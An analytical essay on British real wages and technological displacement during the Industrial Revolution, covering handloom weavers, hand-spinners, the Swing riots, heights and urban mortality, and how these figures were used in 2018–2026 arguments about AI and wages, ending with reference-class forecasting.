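Handloom weavers in the cotton trade lost nearly three-quarters of their money pay between 1805 and 1830, but their losses barely affect a national average. The 240,000 weavers made up about 4 per cent of Britain's roughly six million workers in 1820. If they had started on average pay and then lost 60 per cent of it, their loss would take 2.4 percentage points off the growth of the average. With that same loss, average pay would still rise by about 9 per cent if all other workers gained 12 per cent, the figure in Feinstein's series, and by about 42 per cent if they gained 46.5 per cent, Clark's figure.

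Three of the five series (Lindert and Williamson, Clark, and Humphries and Weisdorf) use no figures for weavers' pay. Crafts found that labour's share of income had hardly changed, but called the effect of mechanization on some workers "devastating". Both can be true because gains in one trade can offset losses in another.

### The handloom weavers

Machine spinning at first made weavers prosperous. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours in the early eighteenth century, 2,000 hours on the machine that Samuel Crompton introduced in 1780, and 300 hours by about 1795. The extra yarn increased demand for weavers. Weaving was easy to learn, needed little equipment and could occupy a whole family at home, so people crowded into it.

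The number of weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, then fell to 43,000 by 1850. Their pay began to fall much sooner. According to Crafts, they earned 75d. a week in 1770, 276d. in 1805 and 75d. again by 1830. Comparing 1770 with 1830 would therefore show no change in money pay, but the cost of living on Clark's index was 36 per cent higher in the 1830s than in the 1780s, so 75d. bought about a quarter less.

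In 1806 weavers earned 240d. a week, about twice as much as cotton factory workers, who earned 121d. By 1820 weavers earned 99d., 20 per cent less than factory workers, who earned 124d., though Acemoglu and Johnson describe the gap as more than 25 per cent.

These are rough averages. Merchants paid weavers by the piece, so weekly earnings depended on how much cloth each one made, and weavers seem to have worked longer as rates fell. By tradition they worked four days a week in the good years before 1800, but by the 1830s they worked six days a week, 14 to 16 hours a day. If the four-day week still held in 1805, daily pay fell 82 per cent by 1830, from 69d. to 12½d., while weekly pay fell 73 per cent.

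Much of the evidence about weavers comes from parliamentary inquiries that followed their own petitions, so witnesses had a reason to exaggerate. An 1835 inquiry calculated how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's wage would buy. The average of the four amounts fell from 281 lb in 1797–1804 to 103 lb in 1818–1825. Potatoes dominate that average, because the earlier wage bought 826 lb of them and only 55 lb of meat. But Acemoglu and Johnson note that people with no sympathy for the weavers also described their poverty. The fall is also too large to be explained by exaggeration or the averaging method. Weavers' real pay more than halved between 1806 and 1820 using either Allen's or Clark's prices. The weavers' losses are therefore much better established than the national average.

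### Machines, crowding and the weavers who stayed

It is less clear how much of the fall in pay the power loom caused. Weavers' pay fell by 201 pence a week between 1805 and 1830, and 177 pence of that fall had happened by 1820. Britain had only 14,150 power looms in 1820, up from 2,400 in 1813. According to the historian David Landes, a power loom worked hardly faster than a handloom in the first decade of the nineteenth century, and its advantage reached 7½ to 1 only by the mid-1820s. Even at that later speed, the power looms of 1820 would have made less than a third of the cloth.

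The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, a summary of Acemoglu and Johnson's article, attributes the collapse in handloom weavers' pay simply to the spread of the power loom between 1800 and 1820. A few cheap producers can push down the price of all cloth, so the early power looms may have done more harm than their numbers suggest. But almost anyone could enter the trade, and the number of handloom weavers rose by 30 per cent between 1806 and 1820. This crowding probably accounts for much of the fall in pay. The power loom's clearest effect came later. Britain had at least 100,000 power looms by 1833, and most of the remaining handloom jobs disappeared over the next seventeen years.

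One of the two main reasons Acemoglu and Johnson give for so many weavers staying in such a badly paid trade is that they valued their independence. A weaver at home chose his own hours and worked beside his family, whereas a mill imposed fixed hours and close supervision. E. P. Thompson thought that cost-of-living series missed what workers fought hardest over, and he described going into a mill as a fall in status from a self-motivated man to a "hand".

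The other reason is that weavers had few other jobs to move into. Cotton factories added about 36,000 workers between 1806 and 1820, when there were more than 200,000 weavers. Spinning was already mechanized, no other industry in Lancashire was booming, and the enclosure of common land had made it harder to return to farming. Factories also preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control, so an adult man could not count on getting one of the new jobs.

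A lack of other jobs explains well why handloom weavers stayed in the trade before 1820. It explains less well why about 240,000 remained in 1831, because factory work expanded during the 1820s and paid more. Some of them presumably preferred low pay at home, and others had trouble getting mill work because they were older or male. The totals don't show how many weavers were in each group.

### Women who spun at home

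The cheap yarn that made weavers prosperous had already begun to put hand-spinners out of work. Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, a summary of his 2026 article in *Past & Present*, that about 700,000 people in Britain spun wool, cotton or flax by hand around 1770, nearly all of them women and some children. They made up 8 per cent of the population, or "nearly one in six women and children", according to the article as quoted in the Financial Times' *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?* His 2023 working paper, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution*, had put the figure at up to 20 per cent of women and children.

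Cotton spinners lost their work first, followed by wool and flax spinners. In the working paper, the effects on women and households begin in the 1780s and last until at least the mid-1830s. By then factories had entirely replaced spinning at home.

Britain had no unemployment statistics, so Schneider collected more than 200 written sources that described what work women could get. The three largest are Arthur Young's tours of around 1770, Frederick Eden's survey of 1797, and the answers that 1,563 parishes gave to the Poor Law Commission in 1834. Young found work for women widely available, and more than half of the places he described had spinning. Eden found only a handful of places with little or seasonal work. In 1834, 34 per cent of parishes reported little or irregular work for women, 19 per cent reported seasonal work, and 14 per cent reported none. Some parishes are counted in both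 of the first two groups.

The 1770 and 1834 sources may cover different places, so Schneider also compared the parishes that appear in both. More than 40 per cent of these parishes had spinning around 1770, and none did by the 1830s. Only one had little or irregular work for women around 1770, compared with half in the 1830s.

The matching removes differences between places but not between informants. Young was writing about farming, while the parishes of 1834 were answering a commission about poverty. The population had also grown a lot, and farmers had less winter work to offer, so some women would have struggled to find work even if spinning had survived. But several parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked. There is no serious doubt that spinning work disappeared, and its loss very probably caused much of the later shortage of work for women.

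Textile factories had too few jobs for the spinners who lost work. In 1851 less than 1 per cent of the population held the factory jobs that the new machines had created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Schneider calculates that about 7.5 per cent of the population would have needed other work. Some women took up weaving, so the same families could lose spinning in the 1780s and weaving after 1805. Many women found only seasonal or insecure farm work, and some found none. They had spun during the months when farms did not need them, so losing that work often left them poor for the winter rather than out of work all year.

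The figure of 700,000 is an estimate of how many people spun, often part-time. Schneider does not claim to know how many women became unemployed. The losses were spread over about fifty years, and many of the women without work in 1834 had not been born in 1770. The spinning work their mothers could have expected to get was no longer available to them.

Most national series would miss this loss even if historians knew its exact size. Clark, for instance, assumes that women's total earnings were a quarter of men's in every year. If spinning had raised the ratio to a third in the 1780s, the combined real earnings of men and women would have risen by about 40 per cent instead of 49 by the 1840s. The one-third ratio is only an illustration, and historians who study family income face the same gap in the records.

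### Threshing machines and the Captain Swing riots

Farm labourers earned up to half of their winter income by threshing, which meant beating grain with flails to separate it from its husks. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786 that threatened this work, and farmers adopted it more quickly after 1810. A horse-driven machine multiplied output per worker by about five and a water-driven one by about ten. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began the Captain Swing riots, which spread to 45 counties and included more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities.

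In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether the machines had caused the riots. They used 549 newspaper advertisements and official farming surveys to locate machines, then compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6 per cent of parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1 per cent of those with at least one.

This comparison could mislead in either direction. Farmers who feared a riot might not have bought a machine, and poor parishes might have had both more machines and angrier labourers without the machines causing the anger. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil to estimate the machines' effect. Early machines were profitable only for threshing wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on Britain's heavy clay. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil. The share of heavy soil had no clear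 relation to riots before 1830, to poor relief or to population density. Riots were rarer on heavy clay, as expected if machines caused riots and soil affected riots only through the machines.

The estimated size of the effect depends heavily on the method. The simple comparison, with controls, gives 0.35 to 0.39 extra riots for each recorded machine, and the soil method gives 6.4 to 6.6. The estimates differ partly because the records miss most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had appeared in the advertisements.

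The larger estimate, 6.4 riots per machine, is too large to take literally. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines, so the estimate implies 0.40 riots per parish, but only 0.31 took place. At the bottom of the estimate's margin of error, about 3.2 riots per machine, the machines would account for nearly two-thirds of the riots. On the simple comparison, they account for about 8 per cent. The study gives good evidence that threshing machines caused riots, but it does not settle what share they caused.

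The effect on employment was smaller than the violence might suggest. Caprettini and Voth give winter unemployment as 7.6 per cent where machines had spread and 5.5 per cent elsewhere. But their summary data put the average winter rate at 12.8 per cent, so the two figures more likely show how far winter unemployment exceeded summer unemployment. Either way, the difference is about two percentage points. A series of day wages does not measure even this loss of working days.

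Labourers near manufacturing towns could look for other work there. In the half of parishes closest to such towns, the link between machines and riots was about a third as strong as in the rest. Caprettini and Voth treat this result as tentative because the soil method does not work well on half the sample.

### Heights

Adult height depends partly on how well people ate as children, how often they were ill and how hard they worked. Historians can therefore use average height as evidence about living conditions without needing wages or prices. Floud, Wachter and Gregory, in *Height, Health, and History*, used records of army and Royal Marines recruits and of boys sent to sea by the Marine Society, a charity. They estimate that heights rose for much of the early industrial period and fell in the second quarter of the nineteenth century.

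In *Optimists or pessimists?*, Cinnirella (2008) revised the earlier estimates and found a more pessimistic trend. Nutrition, as measured by height, worsened substantially between 1740 and 1865, with only a partial recovery among people born between 1805 and 1814. He suggested that enclosure and the decline of cottage industry could explain part of the fall.

The dispute is mainly about who enlisted. The army turned away men below a minimum height, so historians have to estimate how many short men are missing from the records. When civilian pay improved, healthy men with good prospects also had less reason to volunteer, so the average recruit could become shorter while the population grew taller. The World Economic Forum's *Did the industrial revolution make people shorter?* (2015) compares the heights of American volunteers with those of soldiers in countries with conscription, where recruits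 had much less choice.

An optimist could use self-selection to explain why recruits were shorter after 1830, when civilian pay was rising. But it is a poor explanation for shorter recruits in the late eighteenth century, when real wages barely rose even in Clark's series.

Recruits' heights depended on disease as well as food. *Did Smallpox Reduce Height?* (1996) considers whether smallpox stunted children. If it did, a decline in smallpox would have made recruits taller even if their diet had not improved. Worse disease in crowded towns would have made them shorter. The economic historian John Komlos concluded that people's biological standard of living could fall while their real wages rose. Shorter recruits are therefore evidence against a large early improvement in overall living standards, but they cannot show whether Feinstein or Clark was right about wages.

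### Deaths in the towns

Industrial towns grew faster than their sanitation. Bradford's population rose from 29,000 to 77,000 between 1801 and 1831. In parts of Manchester, 7,095 people shared 33 privies, about 215 people to each. The historians Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney argued that industrial cities suffered a mortality crisis between about 1830 and 1850.

Romola Davenport disputed much of this in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*. She found that survival in towns had improved dramatically in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. Deaths rose again from about 1830 to the 1860s, especially in early childhood, enough to stop national life expectancy from improving. In *Nineteenth-century mortality trends* (2021), she argued that there was no robust evidence of a major fall in urban life expectancy, and that more young children were dying in the countryside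 too.

National life expectancy can stall while towns become healthier. Suppose people live to 45 on average in the countryside and 32 in towns, and the towns' share of the population rises from 20 to 40 per cent. The national average falls from 42.4 to 39.8 years with no change in either place. Life expectancy in towns would have to rise to 38.5 to keep the national average at 42.4. Davenport thinks that without earlier improvements in the towns, Britain's rapid urbanization would have substantially reduced national life expectancy.

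*Mortality, migration and epidemiological change in English cities, 1600-1870* suggests that scarlet fever was one likely cause of the rise in child deaths. The disease itself seems to have become more deadly, and early-childhood deaths rose at about the same time across Europe and North America. Crowding made the disease worse in towns, but higher pay would not have prevented the epidemics. The article also warns that Manchester and Liverpool had unusually high child mortality for their density, partly because so many destitute Irish migrants lived there, so Engels' Manchester was not a typical industrial town.

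Mortality also tracks the wage series poorly. Survival in towns improved in decades when real wages hardly rose, and stopped improving at about the time every series shows wages growing faster. A family in the 1840s could earn more than its grandparents had and still be more likely to lose a young child than a similar family twenty years earlier. Measuring welfare requires counting both wages and mortality. The small deductions that Feinstein and others made for town life involve a judgement about how much extra pay would make up for the risk.

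### How common such losses were

Historians know about the weavers and the Swing rioters partly because the weavers petitioned Parliament and the rioters burned barns. Trades that declined quietly or adjusted without much suffering left fewer records, so the famous cases cannot show what usually happened.

English bootmaking is a counterexample. Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026) quotes the abstract of a study that uses more than 170 million individual census records from 1851 to 1911. As machines took over, 152,000 craft jobs disappeared and 144,000 new ones appeared. Existing bootmakers rarely lost their work, and the craft shrank mainly because young men stopped entering it.

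The handloom weavers' history was nearly the reverse of the bootmakers', since newcomers kept joining while pay collapsed. Bootmaking also mechanized in a richer economy with more alternatives, so its easier transition does not show that the earlier ones were easy. Schneider calls hand-spinning atypical because it employed so many people and because output per worker rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. He and Jonathan Jayes have found other trades that machines replaced, some with long-term unemployment, but nobody has a full list for the period. The detailed census records used for bootmaking begin in 1851, after hand-spinning and most of the handloom weavers had gone.

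## How the series entered the argument over AI, 2018 to 2026

Few people who write about AI and pay cite a wage series directly. Most cite Allen's comparison of output with wages, or say only that British pay stagnated for several decades while industry grew. Their conclusions vary widely in strength. The consumption wage is enough to support the claim that workers' living standards rose slowly, but the claim that owners of capital took the gains requires evidence on labour's share of income. Much of the writing since 2018 concludes from slow wage growth that capital took the gains.

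### Frey, Acemoglu and an early correction

Carl Benedikt Frey's *The Technology Trap* (2019) brought Allen's figures to a wide audience. Frey was already known for a 2013 study with Michael Osborne, which estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. He repeated Allen's finding that output per worker rose 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose 12 per cent. He argued that the early machines mostly replaced workers, and that British governments had sided with the machines' owners against rioters. He warned that because workers in a modern democracy can vote, a long pause in wage growth under AI might lead them to block the technology, even if later generations would have gained from it. Crafts's later finding about labour's share does little to weaken this warning, which depends on what workers experience rather than on who receives the profits.

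Also in 2019, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo published a theory of automation that writers on AI now often apply to Britain. As Li Jia and Zhang Dandan summarize it in Caixin, production consists of many tasks, each performed by labour or capital. A machine that takes over a task reduces the demand for labour (the displacement effect). Technology can also make people more productive in the tasks they keep, and it can create new tasks that people do better than machines (the reinstatement effect). Pay and employment depend on which effect is strongest.

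In a simple invented example, an economy spends equally on ten tasks. Workers perform six of them and receive 60 per cent of income. If machines take over one of the six, labour's share falls to 50 per cent, and output per worker must rise by 20 per cent to keep the product wage unchanged (0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6). The claim that displacement dominated in industrial Britain therefore implies that labour's share fell. On Crafts's figures, labour's share rose slightly between 1800 and 1840, so the claim is doubtful for the country as a whole, although displacement did eventually destroy handloom weaving.

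Acemoglu and Simon Johnson's *Power and Progress* (2023) attacked the belief that better technology automatically raises wages, which they called the "productivity bandwagon". They argued that technology raises wages only if it makes additional workers more valuable to employers and workers have enough bargaining power to claim part of the gain. Their 2024 article acknowledged that historians dispute how economy-wide real wages moved, and used the collapse in handloom weavers' pay as its main evidence instead. It also described how the economist David Ricardo assured the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, then changed his mind soon afterwards.

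Relying on the weavers was a good choice because their losses are large whichever historian's prices one uses. In the argument over AI, their case is evidence that workers in a large trade can lose most of their income, but not that average pay will stagnate.

Crafts released his recalculation in May 2020. On 22 June the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2020), a Washington think tank that favours rapid innovation, used it against people who cite industrial Britain as a warning about new technology. ITIF reported that wages had risen by 12 per cent and GDP per worker by 16 per cent between 1770 and 1820, and concluded that growth had been slow for everyone rather than a boon for the rich. Stopping in 1820 made the gap between wages and output per worker look small. By 1830 output per worker was about 25 per cent above its 1770 level, while the consumption wage was only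 14 per cent above.

### An optimist's warning and ITIF's reply

In August 2025 James Pethokoukis, an American policy writer who is usually optimistic about technology, described the pause in the *Washington Post*. Productivity had risen while wages stagnated, he wrote, factory owners had received most of the early gains, and the delay had fed years of unrest. The passage contains no figures or dates. Atkinson (2025) quoted it in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* and called it a misreading of history. As Atkinson understood him, Pethokoukis feared that politicians would slow AI down rather than wait for the gains to spread.

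Pethokoukis used the idea again in a later newsletter, *The pause before the gale*, which described a likely "Engels' Pause in a minor key". In this scenario, AI spreads gradually through offices and many workers' wages lag behind productivity, but there is no mass unemployment. He regarded this as a transition to much larger gains. Optimists can use Allen's account as easily as pessimists can, because Allen found that wages grew faster than output after 1840.

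Atkinson, replying for ITIF in December 2025, argued that many prominent historians had found earlier gains for workers. His main evidence was a quotation from an article in the *Economic History Review*, which said that material gains after 1820 were "even bigger" than optimists had previously claimed. Lindert and Williamson published the article in 1983, and the quotation is from their summary of their own findings. They later reduced their estimate, and Feinstein's was much lower still. Atkinson did not give the article's authors or date, or mention the later revision.

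Even in its original form, Lindert and Williamson's article gives Atkinson's case limited support. He was disputing the claim that workers waited more than fifty years to benefit, but in the article's index, blue-collar real earnings were slightly lower in 1819 than in 1755. Lindert and Williamson advised pessimists to move their case to the years from 1750 to 1820.

Atkinson's second source, an article in *Oxford Economic Papers*, is the journal version of Crafts's recalculation. It supports Atkinson's claim that labour's share changed little, although he dates the finding to 1820–1870 and the series in Crafts's 2020 version ends in 1860. But Crafts also found that living standards had risen slowly, and put "slow real wage growth" in his title. Atkinson took his evidence on wages from two of the most optimistic historians, and his evidence on distribution from a calculation that uses the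 pessimists' earnings estimates.

He also blamed poor harvests, the debt left by the French wars and slow productivity growth. These may help explain the slow growth of wages, but they are not evidence against it. The debt may also have made the distribution of income worse, since taxpayers paid the interest mostly to British bondholders. His point about productivity is much stronger, because productivity grew too slowly before 1830 to give factory owners a huge gain to keep from their workers.

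Atkinson also argued that competition forces firms with new machines to cut their prices, which leaves no lasting surplus for the owners. Prices did fall in the cotton industry, but much of the benefit went to customers abroad. His remark that Engels' name is itself a reason for suspicion does not count against Allen's figures, because Allen chose the name in 2009 and did not take the figures from Engels.

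The same month, Kishtainy's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025), an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, presented the pause as an established pattern. He wrote that real wages stagnated in the early decades and rose in line with productivity only after the mid-nineteenth century. He cited Allen but gave no percentages and mentioned no rival wage estimates.

Kishtainy cited Crafts only for the finding that steam had little effect on productivity before 1830. He had explained that displacement reduces labour's share of income, and he then wrote that displacement had dominated in the early Industrial Revolution. He did not mention Crafts's work on labour's share, which is the obvious evidence against this. Kishtainy's advice on AI is sounder than his history because it does not depend on what happened to British wages. He wanted governments to guide the technology so that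 many people share the gains, and he reported Acemoglu and Restrepo's proposal for AI in schools and hospitals that would require more teachers and doctors.

### The Economist's case for the employers

In May 2026, The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* used the newer research to argue that Engels' pause is a poor guide to AI. It accepted that real wages "barely budged" between 1790 and 1840, but said that steam power had spread slowly, with only about 160,000 horsepower in use in Britain in 1830, roughly as much as 1,000 modern cars. It added that the number of people in work had grown from 4.5 million to 12 million between 1760 and 1860. The article also noted that wages look much better when divided by the GDP deflator instead of consumer prices, and quoted Crafts's view that the period is "not a template" for technology that cuts labour's share.

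The Economist inferred from the better performance of the product wage that the average employer had paid workers "reasonably fairly". It argued that the problem for workers was the cost of living, which it blamed on war and grain tariffs. Its text did not mention the wage estimates by Clark or by Humphries and Weisdorf, although both would have strengthened its case.

The deflator is the right choice for studying distribution, and on Crafts's figures the product wage grew slightly faster than output per worker between 1790 and 1840. But growth rates cannot show whether pay was fair to begin with. Suppose a worker produced goods worth £40 a year and received £20, and fifty years later both figures were 40 per cent higher at constant prices. The worker would then receive £28 out of £56, which is still half, so someone who thought the original division exploitative would have no reason to think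 the new one fairer.

The national deflator is also a poor guide to any particular employer's situation. Cotton manufacturers' prices fell much faster than the average, so they had to sell more and more cloth to cover the same money wage. But on Clark's figures, farm day wages rose by 61 per cent between the 1780s and the 1840s, while the price of milk, butter and cheese rose by 58 per cent. A dairy farmer therefore had to sell hardly any more butter to cover a day's wage. Whether he paid fairly depends on how much more his labourers produced, which the national figures do not show.

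The Economist's account of prices is also incomplete. It says that food prices rose steadily and sometimes soared, but the cost of living fell after the French wars. The article concludes that the villains were "politicians, not machines", but the consumption wage lagged behind the product wage partly because machines had made exported cloth so cheap.

A fair division of income does not answer the complaint about living standards either. The consumption wage rose by only 16 per cent between 1790 and 1840, less than half as much as output per worker. The Economist said that wages grew no more slowly in this period than in the half-century before it. Crafts's figures show wage growth of about 0.3 per cent a year between 1790 and 1840, compared with 0.45 per cent between 1770 and 1790, so the claim depends on wage growth before 1770, for which there is less evidence.

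The article also said that no technology had ever spread fast enough to cause lasting mass unemployment. The machines that replaced hand-spinning may be an exception, although nobody knows how many spinners they put out of work.

For AI, The Economist proposed watching the United States for GDP per person growing by more than 2.5 per cent a year, together with weak real wages, a jump in profits and big job losses in many industries. Some of this has happened. In September Fortune (2026) reported that labour's share of income had fallen to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947, while profit margins were at a record high. Pay had risen by 2.6 per cent, leaving it flat or slightly down after inflation.

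But output had grown by only 1.7 per cent, well below The Economist's threshold. The economist Gregory Daco told Fortune that the productivity gains came from a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and investment, not from AI. The data are not yet evidence that AI caused a shift away from labour, though they are much better evidence of such a shift than anyone has for Britain in 1840.

### O'Connor's objection to the whole argument

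In June 2026 Sarah O'Connor, a columnist at the Financial Times, argued that wage series were the wrong place to look for lessons. She described people in technology circles countering one measure of real wages with another, and doubted that either was much use as evidence about AI. She considered the historical data patchy and unreliable. Britain had also lacked universal suffrage, legal trade unions and a modern welfare state, so even if historians could agree on what had happened to wages then, she saw no reason to expect the same today.

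O'Connor's main objection was that pay leaves out much of what people fought over, including health, working hours, child labour and independence. She quoted E. P. Thompson on this and saw the same pattern in current disputes about AI's environmental impact, intellectual property and children's safety. When the AI company Anthropic interviewed 80,000 users of its chatbot Claude, users worried about its reliability and about losing their mental abilities, as well as about jobs. She recommended studies of particular groups, such as Schneider's work on hand-spinners, and the novels of the period. The novels were a suggestion from Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, an economic research centre.

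She is right that no wage index can measure independence or the loss of a child, but the data are more reliable on some questions than on others. The main series agree that real pay changed little before 1810, and none of them shows a fall between 1780 and 1840. These findings contradict both the claim that workers became steadily poorer for half a century and the claim that the machines soon made them much better off.

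The difference in institutions is a stronger objection, but it applies equally to the novels, whose characters had no welfare state either. Unions were also legal from 1824, although they remained weak. The novels have other problems as evidence. Charlotte Brontë's *Shirley* (1849) is about machine-breaking in 1811 and 1812, before she was born. Anthony Trollope's *The Way We Live Now* (1875) is mainly about financial fraud in London. Elizabeth Gaskell knew industrial Manchester well when she wrote *North and South* in the 1850s, but readers cannot learn from a novel how common its characters' experiences were.

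O'Connor ended with Sissy, the schoolgirl in Charles Dickens's *Hard Times* who cannot say whether a nation with "fifty millions of money" is prosperous unless she knows who has it. Historians who estimate labour's share are trying to answer Sissy's question about distribution. O'Connor's best example of an overlooked group also depends on counting, since Schneider had to estimate how many people spun before he could show how much work had disappeared. O'Connor's argument gives readers good reason to distrust a single national average, but much less reason to give up on historical statistics.

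### The old figures in 2026

The older account continued to circulate despite the newer research. In February, Fortune (2026) said that pay had stagnated for more than fifty years during the Industrial Revolution and that this might be happening again. In June, the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) republished *AI加剧美国财富不平等* (2026) from a research group's WeChat account. The article said that productivity had doubled in the first fifty years of the Industrial Revolution while real wages hardly rose, and that capital had taken all the gains. It concluded that the world was already deep in an AI version of the pause.

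The claim also appeared at a leading machine-learning conference. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, cited Allen and Frey for a stagnation of wages from 1790 to 1830, and warned that average living standards could "plummet" for forty years. They used this to argue for research on token taxes, surcharges on the use of AI models. Crafts's figures do show near-stagnation in those years, but with a small rise in wages rather than a sharp fall. Irwin and colleagues also cited Allen when they blamed workers' lack of bargaining power, but that argument is Acemoglu and Johnson's. Allen's explanation in 2009 was that capital was scarce.

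In *The Digital Engels' Pause*, Machajewski (2026) began with Allen's estimates that output per worker rose 46 per cent and real wages 12 per cent. He then reported that Crafts had lowered the output figure to about 39 per cent, and that Clark and Humphries and Weisdorf had found larger gains for workers. He concluded that no revision removes the gap between output and pay, but Clark's does, because in his series wages grew slightly faster than output between 1780 and 1840. In Humphries and Weisdorf's series, yearly income almost kept up with output. Machajewski also left out Crafts's main finding, on labour's share, and wrote that almost all the gains had gone to owners of capital.

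He expected that, if the British pattern held, AI's first decades would bring rising output and flat wages. His most relevant modern evidence was an American payroll study, which found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other workers. By his own account, employers had adjusted the number of workers rather than their pay. This fall in employment is a serious problem for young people, but it differs from the slow wage growth in Allen's series.

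In China the pause became a common theme in the autumn. Li Jia, an economist at Singapore Management University, and Zhang Dandan wrote a four-part column about it in Caixin in September. They used Allen's model, in which technology first advances faster than the supply of capital, and capital later makes labour more valuable. They thought the first stage might apply to AI, because companies cannot turn money into chips, power and data centres as quickly as the models improve. The second stage was less certain, since AI can replace workers as well as help them. In the final part, they left the outcome open, saying it depended largely on how people use the technology.

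Their argument about data centres makes sense whether or not Allen was right about Britain. Their historical argument is weaker, because Crafts estimates that the profit rate hardly changed between 1800 and 1840, when scarce capital should have pushed it up.

On 22 October a media studio called Sanlihe held a seminar in China on how to get past Engels' pause. The financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网) reported on it in *AI时代别让“恩格斯停顿”重演* (2026), which presents the long stagnation of British wages as fact without giving figures. The speakers disagreed about the remedy. Zhao Wen, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wanted a slower transition, while the Peking University economist Su Jian emphasized new demand and retraining. Wang Song, of the Central Party School, said that rich countries had escaped the pause through collective bargaining, new kinds of work and unequal trade with poorer countries.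 Collective bargaining is unlikely to have started the recovery in Britain, because real wages were already growing faster in the 1840s, when few workers had it.

In November Qi Hao (2026), an economist at Renmin University, wrote in *Chinese Social Sciences Today* that the pause results from a general law of capitalist accumulation and recurs throughout the history of capitalism. He cited no British wage series. If the law requires a falling labour share, Britain after 1800 fits it poorly on Crafts's figures and even less well on Clark's. As evidence of a new pause, Qi cited a fall in American workers' share of income to 51.6 per cent in 2025, five percentage points lower than in 2000. That is below the record low *Fortune* reported for 2026, so the two figures must measure labour's share differently.

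On 1 December Zhang Yi (2026), the chief economist of a Chinese securities firm, repeated the gains of 46 and 12 per cent on the news site China.com.cn. He attributed them to Engels' book of 1845, but Allen published them in 2009, and Engels had no GDP estimates to work from. Zhang concluded that a pause is a temporary lag that China can avoid. He proposed linking pay to productivity in industries that use AI heavily, and giving workers some of the gain as time off.

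The table compares four of the claims made in 2026 with Crafts's figures for the same dates. For the claim about the first fifty years, it uses 1770 to 1820.

| Claim | Made by | Output per worker | Consumption wage | Product wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output up 46%, real wages up 12%, 1780–1840 | Machajewski; Zhang | up 38% | up 21% | up 44% |
| Real wages barely rose, 1790–1840 | The Economist | up 38% | up 16% | up 43% |
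| Output per worker rose rapidly, wages stagnated, 1790–1830 | Irwin and colleagues | up 20% | up less than 5% | up 27% |
| Productivity doubled, wages hardly rose, first fifty years | 虎嗅网 | up 16% | up 12% | up about 12% |

Most of these writers could correct the consumption wage and keep their advice, because even the corrected wage lagged behind output over every period in the table. But the product wage rose faster than output per worker in the three periods that end in 1830 or 1840, so a writer who uses those years to predict that AI's owners will take the gains needs other evidence.

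## Whether industrial Britain is a usable reference class for AI

Even if every British figure were correct, we would still have to decide how much to infer about AI from one country's experience two centuries ago. Psychologists and planners have developed a method for forecasting from past cases, which we can use to judge this inference.

### Forecasting from past cases

A publisher who wants to predict the sales of a new novel has read the manuscript and also knows how novels usually sell. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, argued that people in this position rely too much on the manuscript and too little on the sales records. They proposed starting from the average for similar cases, then moving towards the forecaster's own estimate only as far as such estimates have proved reliable:

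forecast = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between past estimates and actual outcomes. In their example, similar books sell 4,000 copies on average, the publisher expects this one to sell 12,000, and r is 0.6, so the forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800.

The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a procedure for estimating the cost of public works, and the British government decided in 2004 to use it for large transport projects. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg 2006) retells Kahneman's story of a team in Israel writing a school curriculum. The team expected to finish within 18 to 30 months. Then a member who was an expert on curricula recalled that about 40 per cent of comparable teams had given up and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years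 later.

In Flyvbjerg's procedure, a planner finds a class of similar past projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project within it. His *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) gives 20 to 30 projects as the usual minimum. Industrial Britain is only one case, and the five main wage series all measure it, so the spread among them reflects historians' uncertainty about Britain. A forecaster needs to know how much outcomes differ from one technology or country to another, which that spread does not measure.

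Kahneman and Tversky recognized that some problems, such as predicting when leukaemia would be cured, are "essentially unique" because hardly any relevant outcomes exist. They thought an expert could use only knowledge of the case itself for such problems. Flyvbjerg adds that forecasters struggle to choose a reference class for unfamiliar technologies, and that reference-class forecasting may miss unprecedented outcomes.

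Choosing among cases is difficult even when there are many of them. A sixty-year-old who smokes and runs marathons belongs to two classes, smokers and marathon runners, whose death rates differ. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every probability is relative to some condition, so nobody needs to find the runner's one true chance of dying. The runner has one probability as a smoker and another as a marathon runner. But an insurer still has to decide which figure to act on, and Hájek concedes that this part of the problem remains.

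The same difficulty applies to AI. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI with nuclear technology for its risks, with the Industrial Revolution for its effects on work, and with the past fifty years of computing for how it spreads. A forecaster who prefers the last comparison would study pay since the 1970s and might never look at wages in industrial Britain.

### The pessimistic argument in four steps

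Most forecasts of a new Engels' pause depend on an argument like this one:

1. British workers' real wages stalled for decades.
2. New technology caused the stall.
3. AI resembles that technology in the ways that mattered.
4. Real wages will therefore probably stall for decades under AI.

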